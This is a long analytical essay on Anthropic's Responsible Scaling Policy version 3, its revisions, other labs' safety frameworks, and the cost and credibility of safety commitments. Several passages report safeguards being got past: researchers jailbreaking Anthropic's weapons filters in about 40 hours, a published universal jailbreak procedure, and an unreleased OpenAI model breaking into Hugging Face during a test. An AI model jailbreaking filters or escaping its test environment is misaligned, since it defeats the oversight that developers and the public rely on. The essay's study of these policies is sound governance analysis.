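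The earlier RSP's goals were set differently. Karnofsky and METR had started from what would keep the risk low, and he assumed that companies would push back on anything they couldn't do. Some of the goals turned out well. Making Claude hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons was ambitious, and Anthropic made enough progress for Karnofsky to call it a partial success. But he thinks the goal of protecting model weights from state-backed attackers within about two years was out of reach without a pause or something close to one. He is less sure how to tell whether a goal is robustly beneficial. Even with jailbreaks, he wonders whether moderate protection across many topics would have been better than strong protection on a few.

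Karnofsky thinks a public goal can influence a company even with no penalty attached. In his view, the old RSP influenced Anthropic mostly because everyone there knew its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who put it at risk met resistance. He expects that missing a goal under the new policy will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He noticed a similar effect after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Staff were still free to change a filter or exempt a customer from it, but when they considered doing so, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

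The record of the Frontier Safety Roadmap is short and hard to interpret. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals, which were to launch a set of "moonshot" security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. A company can launch a project or write a report without making anything safer, though Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Another goal, to outperform its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, required an actual result, and Anthropic reached it nearly three months early. Either the public goal pushed people to work faster or the target was easier than it looked, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the team would have done without the public goal.

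### What version 3 puts in place of fixed safeguards

Karnofsky thinks the old RSP's list of thresholds and required safeguards was meant to serve three purposes at once: setting out what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing the company's own risks in public, and pushing the company to build safeguards. Version 3 addresses each purpose separately.

The first is now a set of recommendations for the whole industry, covering four kinds of dangerous ability: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, the capacity for serious sabotage, and automated research. At each threshold, developers should argue that the risk is contained, and Anthropic describes what the argument will probably need to include. It doesn't give a fixed list of controls for future models, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls such a list "overly rigid". Williams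 and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that protection against theft by states now appears only among these recommendations. They wrote the analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own.

Alongside its recommendations, Anthropic gives a shorter list of what it will do regardless of what its rivals do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, or others at least as strong, for known chemical and biological weapons, and extend them to the most likely routes to new ones. It will report on its models' capacity for sabotage and how it monitors them. For automated research, it plans, among other things, to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

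Karnofsky is happy to be specific about ASL-3 because those protections already exist and people understand them fairly well. In the sum above, p is high. He takes the opposite view of a promise to pause. He has written a private document on when Anthropic should pause unilaterally, but has "very low confidence" that he could turn it into precise conditions that would hold up.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with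 such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safety is at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if others didn't adopt them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

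Anthropic now assesses risk publicly in its Risk Reports, where it must state how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must explain the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also either keep its safeguards consistent with those described in a report or disclose noteworthy departures. British corporate governance has a similar arrangement, known as "comply or explain".

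Anthropic promised only limited external review. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer would have great credibility and access to secret material, so the company could do little about an unreasonable verdict. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many of Anthropic's staff have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Ideally, he would have required review at a somewhat lower level of capability, but he says the team partly ran out of time to refine the threshold.

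Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026:

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 (2 April) | Measures the research threshold by progress in AI abilities, not by researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't list | Clearer, with no new duty to pause |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Trust can request external reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Firmer |
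| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons; refines when Anthropic must publish updates on single models | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrows the research threshold; gives fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; lets a report describe the position up to 30 days before publication; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction | Mostly looser, firmer on redactions |

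The new threshold for novel weapons requires more capability than the old one but less damage. A model used to reach it by significantly helping a capable team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The July change to the research threshold excludes a case that some readers might have counted, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic says that this threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". These edits support Karnofsky's claim that good thresholds are hard to write, but they also show how easily a company can change a threshold as its models approach it.

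In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP ahead of its IPO. The article doesn't identify the part, but it was probably the one on automated research, since Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met that threshold.

### Freedom to do nothing

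A company could adopt a policy like version 3, publish a thin Risk Report twice a year, fill its Roadmap with easy goals and still keep every promise. Karnofsky admits that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He answers that outsiders can compare the reports and roadmaps that companies produce. If Anthropic's are good, other companies that publish them will feel pressure to match them, and how much pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. He doesn't think any wording could make a company safer if nobody inside it cared. He used to hope that companies would compete over the text of their policies, but he now expects companies with committed staff to do useful things first and the rest to copy whatever outsiders can see.

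METR's check of the acceleration figure in the August Risk Report shows that such scrutiny can be useful, but METR had seen the unredacted report, and a member of the public comparing two companies would not have. There was also no second company to compare with when Williams and Freund wrote their analysis, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in a structured way. Companies also choose which risks to cover, so readers who compare two reports will learn little about a danger that both leave out. Anthropic, for example, removed nuclear and radiological risks from version 3.0, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why in the policy.

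Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They grew more positive as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a commitment it wouldn't follow. They value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They note that the company kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They think whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

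Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much flexibility, for example by committing to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or by requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Neither promise depends on knowing which safeguards will work in two years, so Karnofsky's argument about foresight gives Anthropic little reason to leave them out. Both promises concern risk governance, the area where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between ordinary practice and the best existing clauses.

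## The case that a company cannot bind itself

If Anthropic had promised a minimum level of staffing or board approval for its most capable models, as Williams and Freund suggested, it could have removed the promise in the next version. Some critics think this right to revise defeats the purpose of a voluntary framework. To them, a promise the company may rewrite is a statement of its current intentions. More detail doesn't make the promise more binding, but may lead people to think it does.

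Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, made an early version of this argument in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first RSP. He objected to a proposed clause that would let a company relax its limits if a less careful rival pulled ahead. He called it the "white knight clause" because no AI company sees itself as the villain, so any of them could use it. He also wanted companies to say how much risk they would accept, for instance as a probability of killing a given share of humanity. Without such a figure, nobody can show that a company has become less careful when it moves its limits.

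Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote the fullest statement of this view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), five weeks after Anthropic rewrote the policy. He concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent", and wants its staff to say "intending" instead of "committed". He thinks the old policy did some good because Anthropic treated breaking its commitments as a serious matter, and he regrets that it gave this up.

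Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. One Anthropic researcher had defended the rewrite as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replied that a company can't find this out by testing firm commitments, because a commitment it is only trying out isn't firm.

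### When rewriting is cheaper than waiting

The earlier calculation about breaking promises left out the option of rewriting them. In that example, keeping a safety promise meant a delay that cost the company $300m. Breaking a vague promise had an expected cost of $100m and breaking a precise one $600m, so only the precise promise made the company wait. Now suppose the company can also rewrite the promise beforehand at a cost of V, which includes the drafting, the arguments with staff and some loss of trust. It will wait only if the delay costs no more than V and no more than the expected cost of breaking the promise. If V is $100m, even the precise promise won't make the company wait, because rewriting it costs less than the delay.

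Detail probably raises V a little, because readers can see exactly what a company has removed from a precise clause. A promise can still bind a company to any delay that costs less than V. This may be why Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised but dropped a commitment that might have stopped its work for years.

### How close the revisions came

Anthropic has tightened its policy as well as loosened it. In October 2024 it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, where it had previously relied on tests fixed in advance. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. But several of its changes loosened a requirement shortly before it would have applied:

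| Change | Direction | Reason given | Time before the old text would have applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSP 2.0, October 2024: requires overall results from ASL-3 safeguards, not specific measures | Looser | Knowledge of risks and safeguards will improve | Seven months |
| RSP 2.1, March 2025: gives up the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Looser | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels | Seven weeks |
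| RSP 2.2, May 2025: excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser | These insiders add little to the relevant risks | Eight days |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026: drops the pause commitment | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Perhaps nine months |
| RSP 3.4, July 2026: narrows the automated-research threshold | Looser | Steady progress needn't lead to acceleration | Perhaps a week |
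| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025: replaces a cap on risk scores with a test of safeguards, and stops tracking persuasion | Partly reworded, partly looser | Other policies deal with persuasion | Three months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, August 2026: rewrite announced | Tighter on monitoring | The old text no longer fits the models | Two weeks |

The closest of these with a firm date is the change to the ASL-3 security standard. Until 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic's policy page called this a minor revision to a footnote. On 22 May, Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4.

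The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The biological and chemical threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without filters, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also thought the number of employees who could steal a model was too small to affect the risk much. For automated research, the threat was mostly sabotage by the AI system, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

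The argument about employees is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who leaked the weights could give everyone a copy without filters. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had also reviewed which attackers the standard should cover, and it didn't say what it had learned since. People may read a standard closely only when they are about to certify that they meet it. But Anthropic didn't say whether it could have met the old version, so outsiders can't tell whether the change corrected an error or avoided a delay.

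It is harder to say when the pause commitment would have mattered. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models, and Anthropic was already publishing reports of this kind. The more demanding requirements came with the upper threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing thresholds at that level within two years. Anthropic said in a November filing that it had met the new policy's research threshold, which is similar to the old upper threshold. If the old threshold would have been met at the same time, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment eight or nine months before it would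 have mattered. Anthropic narrowed the new threshold on 8 July, and METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed it by a week later.

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, let the company deploy a model only if its risk score was medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this rule with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules may permit much the same deployments, although the newer one leaves more to judgement. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High capability in biology.

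The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 followed an accident in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train models at or above a certain level of capability, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour.

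Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework in 2025. In February it recommended a security level for each capability threshold, and in September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Zhu's tally of weakened commitments covers several companies, so it doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's 2026 version strengthened or weakened its commitments.

The companies gave a reason for every change in the table, and some of the reasons are good. But if they were only correcting mistakes, they should sometimes find, just before an expensive requirement applies, that it is too weak. The only example in the table is OpenAI's new monitoring, which OpenAI introduced after a model had escaped. This pattern is roughly what Kydland and Prescott's account of time-inconsistency would predict, although seven changes at two companies are too few to settle the question.

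### The promise to pause

In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, called this an "exceedingly lazy" take. He said the conditions were very clear and quoted the text: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund also say the first RSP contained a commitment to pause.

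The same document let Anthropic change the policy, and it included an escape clause. At first, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2, it was enough that another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might lower" its own safeguards, but would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors' progress or safeguards. It can now go ahead when it isn't sure what its rivals are doing, which is likely to be most of the time, whereas the old text required it to hold back.

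Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When people pointed out that Anthropic could revise the policy, Habryka says, staff often dismissed or insulted them. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said it made no sense to promise to stop alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

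Hubinger now says he meant only that the RSP stated where the lines were, and that he never claimed they wouldn't move. That is literally accurate, but few readers in 2023 would have understood him that way. He adds that the case for such policies always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now thinks is very unlikely.

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the original project, and even the critics describe him as consistent on this point. He wishes the first RSP had sounded less like a unilateral commitment, and he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He accepts there is probably some truth in the claim that people relied on the promise, but he is surprised at how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who acted on it.

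Mowshowitz's post contains some of those specifics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepts that the RSP played some part in recruitment and says the company's language in 2023 and 2024 showed "pretty poor judgement". He disagrees about regulation because he thinks the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Ruben Bloom of LessWrong recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the RSP as the reason to trust the company.

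There is good evidence that employees described the RSP as binding, since one of them did so in writing and another admits that the company gave that impression. The evidence that people relied on it is weaker, because none of these critics describes a particular job, investment or vote that would have gone differently.

The old wording also stayed in place after work on the new version began. Thomas says Anthropic staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025. That May, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment". In February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3 as a "voluntary framework".

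### What a revision costs

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, saying that version 3 took a year of hard work. In the sum above, that would make V large. He wants revising the policy to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than it was for him, and would like people to judge whether a change is good rather than assume that any loosening is bad.

His year of work shows only how much effort one very large revision took. Much of that effort presumably went into designing Risk Reports and Roadmaps, which a company that only wanted to delete a clause could skip. Anthropic made smaller changes quickly, amending version 3 four times in its first five months.

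Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must record the differences in a changelog and publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't judge the substance of its decisions.

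The company also publishes redlines, which mark every change of wording, but mostly for small updates. Its policy page links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It links to none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link to a blog post.

Anthropic keeps a better record of its Roadmap goals. When it completes or substantially changes one, it moves the old text to a public archive with the original date and deadline, so readers can compare the goal with what the company did. For example, the goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants covered filters against both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters. Readers can see this difference and ask about it, though there may have been no chemical bounties to compare with.

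OpenAI and Google DeepMind announce their larger revisions and give reasons for them, but Zhu had to compare successive versions of the frameworks to find out what had happened to individual commitments. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days after they materially change a framework.

A notice period would probably do more than any of these. If Anthropic had been required to announce every loosening 90 days before it took effect, version 2.2 would have applied from 12 August 2025, so Anthropic would have had to activate ASL-3 under the old text on insiders, delay its model or openly break its own rule. The narrower research threshold would have applied from 6 October 2026, after the August Risk Report. The pause commitment would have lapsed on 25 May 2026, almost certainly too early for the delay to change anything. Ninety days' notice would prevent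 last-minute edits, but a company that plans ahead could still loosen its rules in time.

A company could also repeal the notice period, but if the rule covered its own repeal, outsiders would still get 90 days' warning. The company would have to keep a mistaken rule for three months, which is the problem that worries Karnofsky. Someone would also have to decide what counts as loosening. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel weapons loosened it.

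### The next promise

After a reversal, outsiders trust new promises less, so a company that means to keep its word gains less from giving it. In the earlier example, being believed was worth $50m to a company, and a precise promise cost it an expected $20m more than a vague one if it put the chance of pressure at 10 per cent. If outsiders now expect only three in ten such promises to survive until they matter, and reduce their reward to match, the precise promise earns the company $15m. That is less than the extra $20m it costs, so the company is better off being vague. For the precise promise to break even, outsiders have to expect at least four in ten to survive.

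A company that plans to rewrite its promise under pressure doesn't have this problem. If rewriting costs it $100m, it loses that amount whether the promise is vague or detailed, so even a small reward makes the detailed promise worthwhile. Distrust therefore discourages sincere companies from making detailed promises before it discourages insincere ones. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a similar effect, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer an average price, and the owners of good cars stop selling.

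Some people already give Anthropic less credit for making commitments. When Thomas wrote that the company was "committed" under version 3 to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word. A reader of Mowshowitz's post no longer took any of Anthropic's statements at face value. The same reader was distressed that people criticised Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they criticised OpenAI for making light of safety. If the public reacts this way, a company can avoid most of the blame by promising little to begin with.

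Karnofsky responds by asking people to judge companies by their reports and conduct, which doesn't require believing a promise about the future. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He puts more trust in a stand that a company takes now, such as Anthropic's refusal to give way in a dispute with the US Department of War, than in a promise to take one later. He has also said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

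## Do detailed requirements reduce risk or create busy work?

A company can fully comply with a detailed commitment without reducing risk. This concern is one of Karnofsky's main reasons for preferring flexibility, but it combines three problems that need different remedies.

Anthropic's first RSP, which required tests every three months, could burden the company in three ways. The first was the direct cost of the testers' pay, the computing power they used and any delay to a release. The second was diversion. If the testers would otherwise have studied a new danger, the company lost whatever they might have found. The third was effort spent on the letter of the rule, as when testers choose evaluations they can finish on time over ones they would learn more from. Anthropic says its schedule had roughly this effect. A bigger budget covers the direct cost, and new staff reduce diversion, but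 neither keeps people from working to the letter of the rule. Busy work satisfies the text of a requirement but reduces little risk, so how expensive a requirement is doesn't determine how much busy work it creates.

Diverting staff to meet a requirement matters less if the requirement also leads the company to hire more people. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) writes that he believes if-then policies have led companies to put more people and money into safety and security. Once executives see that missing safeguards could delay the next model, they stop treating the safety team as a source of good publicity.

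Suppose a requirement occupies 12 people for a year, and each of them removes 6 units of risk. Each would have removed 10 units by doing the most useful alternative work. If all 12 come from the existing safety team, the company gains 72 units of risk reduction and loses 120. If the company hires six people to meet the requirement, only six leave their old work, so it gains 72 units and loses 60. The requirement breaks even at about five new hires. This calculation assumes that new hires are as effective as existing staff from their first day, which makes the requirement look better than it is.

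Most complaints about the burden of detailed requirements come from people who have to meet them. Karnofsky spent a year advising on the RSP and has helped to plan Anthropic's security, where he says much of the burden is lost productivity. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he points out that he is married to Anthropic's president and isn't a neutral party. Painter reports a complaint from start-ups, some with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research. Karnofsky and the start-ups know what the work involves, but they would also gain from lighter rules. Painter, METR's policy director, has the opposite interest because METR proposed these policies and helps companies write them. Karnofsky is probably most reliable when he credits the old policy with a success,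 since he was arguing for its replacement.

### Filters against jailbreaks

ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models resist persistent attempts to get help with certain weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

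Building the filter was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers, keep it cheap to run and adapt those systems whenever it changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filter. The people involved had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Because the goal was public, the Responsible Scaling Officer could take part in decisions across the company that might affect it. Karnofsky thinks that without this, only some teams would have made the effort, and the models would have stayed easy to jailbreak.

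Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached its present level of protection without something very like the RSP. thezvi, who is much more critical of the company, also lists "(modestly) stronger safeguards" among the old policy's achievements. But Karnofsky is quite unsure whether the protection justified the effort. He says the researchers might have done something better with their time, though he thinks the filter was a good choice because it was useful and fairly quick to build.

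Habryka wouldn't call it a success at all. He thinks someone willing to spend roughly ten hours can get past the safeguards of basically any model, and that a serious attacker would need far more time for the rest of a weapons project. He adds that he has spent only about five hours on the question. The example he linked concerned a chemical weapon, and Drake Thomas replied that Anthropic's ASL-3 protections covered only biological ones at the time. One of the researchers behind the example agreed that they had missed this. After the chemical example, they had also got past the biological filters with about 40 hours of work and reported the flaw, which Anthropic then patched.

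Forty hours is a small obstacle for a determined group that includes experts. But ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop novices, and most of them would have to find their own jailbreak. Habryka accepts that nobody has published a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any question) that anyone could easily copy. The UK's AI Security Institute did publish a procedure that produced a universal jailbreak, after many months of work. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that monitoring is more likely to catch an attacker who has to make many attempts. The filters therefore probably stop a good deal of casual misuse but only delay skilled attackers, which fits thezvi's "modestly".

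### Protecting model weights

The second part of ASL-3 was security against theft. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, particularly limits on how much data can leave its network. A large model's weights fill a very large file, so these limits slow a thief down and give the company more time to notice. For example, stealing a two-terabyte file at 20 gigabytes a day would take 100 days.

Karnofsky thinks the requirement led Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems faster, which he considers a clear benefit. He calls the limits on outgoing data "a pretty good bet", though he sees room for debate. He is less sure that protecting weights deserved so much attention, and worries that the company underinvested in "unsexy" security work, meaning the many small improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

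Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it called for protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded those employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower bar even without the limits on outgoing data, the most prominent piece of work. Anthropic settled the point in May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. The limits may still have been worth building, but if Anthropic had worded the requirement more clearly two years earlier, the security team would have known how much time it had for other work.

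More precise wording wouldn't always have helped. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company said in October 2024 that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden listening and recording devices. An auditor could easily check this, but a company that sweeps every office might still leave old accounts open to anyone with a stolen password. Nick Joseph of Anthropic described a better kind of requirement on 80,000 Hours in 2024. Its test is "Did we succeed?", not whether the company tried or how much it spent. Success is harder to measure for theft than for jailbreaks, because a company may never learn that a theft succeeded. The nearest substitute is to pay skilled people to attempt one.

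### Preparing for attacks by states

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, although it had promised in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later said that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4, but the original promise had also included tests to warn of them.

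Staff understood in general terms that they would have to protect the weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky says that the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 was gone. The company could take on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He also felt pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, because crossing it could have forced a pause.

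Supporters of detailed commitments could reply that if nobody can protect a model from theft by a state, developers should not build it yet. On this view, the requirement was meant to rule out building the model, not to help the security team plan. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone and wouldn't have done so. If he is right about what the company would have done, the requirement could not have made it pause, and it did not help the security team plan either.

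The commitment may also have misled people. Habryka says he often told Anthropic employees that they couldn't secure the weights against states, and that they dismissed him or told him to trust the company's own security experts. He also describes people who argued that the United States had to build powerful AI before China, and who assumed that Anthropic's commitment would keep China from stealing it. A participant who had discussed this level of security with funders and policy researchers replied that none of them had mentioned the RSP, and that they were relying mostly on a RAND report and on arguments that governments might take over some AI development. Habryka answered that he meant other people, mainly people in AI safety research and leaders of effective altruism.

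Few people in the dispute think a company can secure its weights against states while operating as it does now. RAND expects its top security level would probably require help from national security agencies. One commenter suggested that if Claude can run on government systems for classified work, its weights must be safe there. Others replied that governments lose secrets too, and that the same weights are stored in ordinary data centres, which need an internet connection to serve customers. A company could instead keep a model for internal research on isolated servers, but one respondent estimated that building them would halt frontier training for months, if not years.

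Painter also raises the question of how long a company could hold out against a state trying to steal its work. Even a delay might be valuable, because a thief who needs ten months to get a model gains little if rivals catch up with it within a year. A requirement to hold out for a stated time against a stated kind of attacker would be easier to work towards than a requirement to be safe from states, although someone would still have to estimate the time.

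Anthropic has since replaced the distant requirement with smaller goals. One was to build a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices by 30 September 2026. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of this goal. A prototype doesn't protect any weights, but it can show how much these practices slow the work, which a company would need to know before promising them. Version 3 still recommends much more for the industry as a whole, and thezvi notes that it names RAND's second-highest level of security.

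### What compliance costs

Companies have published few figures on the resources that safeguards require, and they measured most of these themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate for monitoring. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured Anthropic's first filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and the company tested a version that needs less computing power in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). METR counted the human attempts behind RE-Bench, its 2024 set of AI research tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report Anthropic's figure for the computing power it uses for safety. The European Commission's impact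 assessment for the AI Act (2021) gives an official estimate, but it covers ordinary "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications.

| Activity | Published figure | Who measured or estimated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute that it monitors | The company |
| Anthropic's first filters | 23.7% more inference compute; refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | The company |
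| Anthropic's newer filters | About 1% more compute; 0.05% of ordinary requests refused | The company |
| Human comparison for RE-Bench | 71 attempts of eight hours each, by 61 experts | METR |
| Biology trial | 153 beginners, June to August 2025 | The researchers |
| All of Anthropic's safety work | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 | The company |
| An ordinary high-risk system under EU law | €6,000–7,000 on a €170,000 system, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | European Commission |

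The 20 per cent overhead that OpenAI reports applies only to the inference (running a trained model) that the company monitors, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If monitored inference took up half of a cluster's work, the overhead would be 10 per cent of the whole. eWeek also reports OpenAI's statement that it won't pass the cost directly to customers.

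The delays may have been a greater burden for OpenAI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped many research workloads until it could isolate them better, and it described "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which suggests that the new rules had delayed some safety research too. A published threshold also led to expensive work. When OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and strengthened the protection of its weights.

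The filters are the best evidence that early estimates of a requirement's burden can mislead. In about a year, Anthropic cut the extra computing power they needed from nearly a quarter to roughly one per cent. On a million ordinary requests, the first version would have refused about 3,800 more than before, while the newer one would refuse about 500. A company that judged the requirement by the first version might have dropped it. But a filter is much more likely to block legitimate questions from biologists, an effect these averages hide. Amodei included Anthropic's very aggressive biology filtering in a list of its responsible decisions when he answered Nathan Calvin's criticism. thezvi, who reports the exchange, agrees that the decisions on the list came at substantial cost.

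Evaluations are cheap by comparison. Experts spent 568 hours on the RE-Bench attempts, which would cost about $85,000 at $150 an hour. But METR also spent months designing the tasks, and Painter says that models soon did about as well on them as people do in the first two hours. He expects such tests to become harder to make and to become obsolete sooner. The biology trial found no significant difference on its main measure between beginners who had AI and those who had only the internet.

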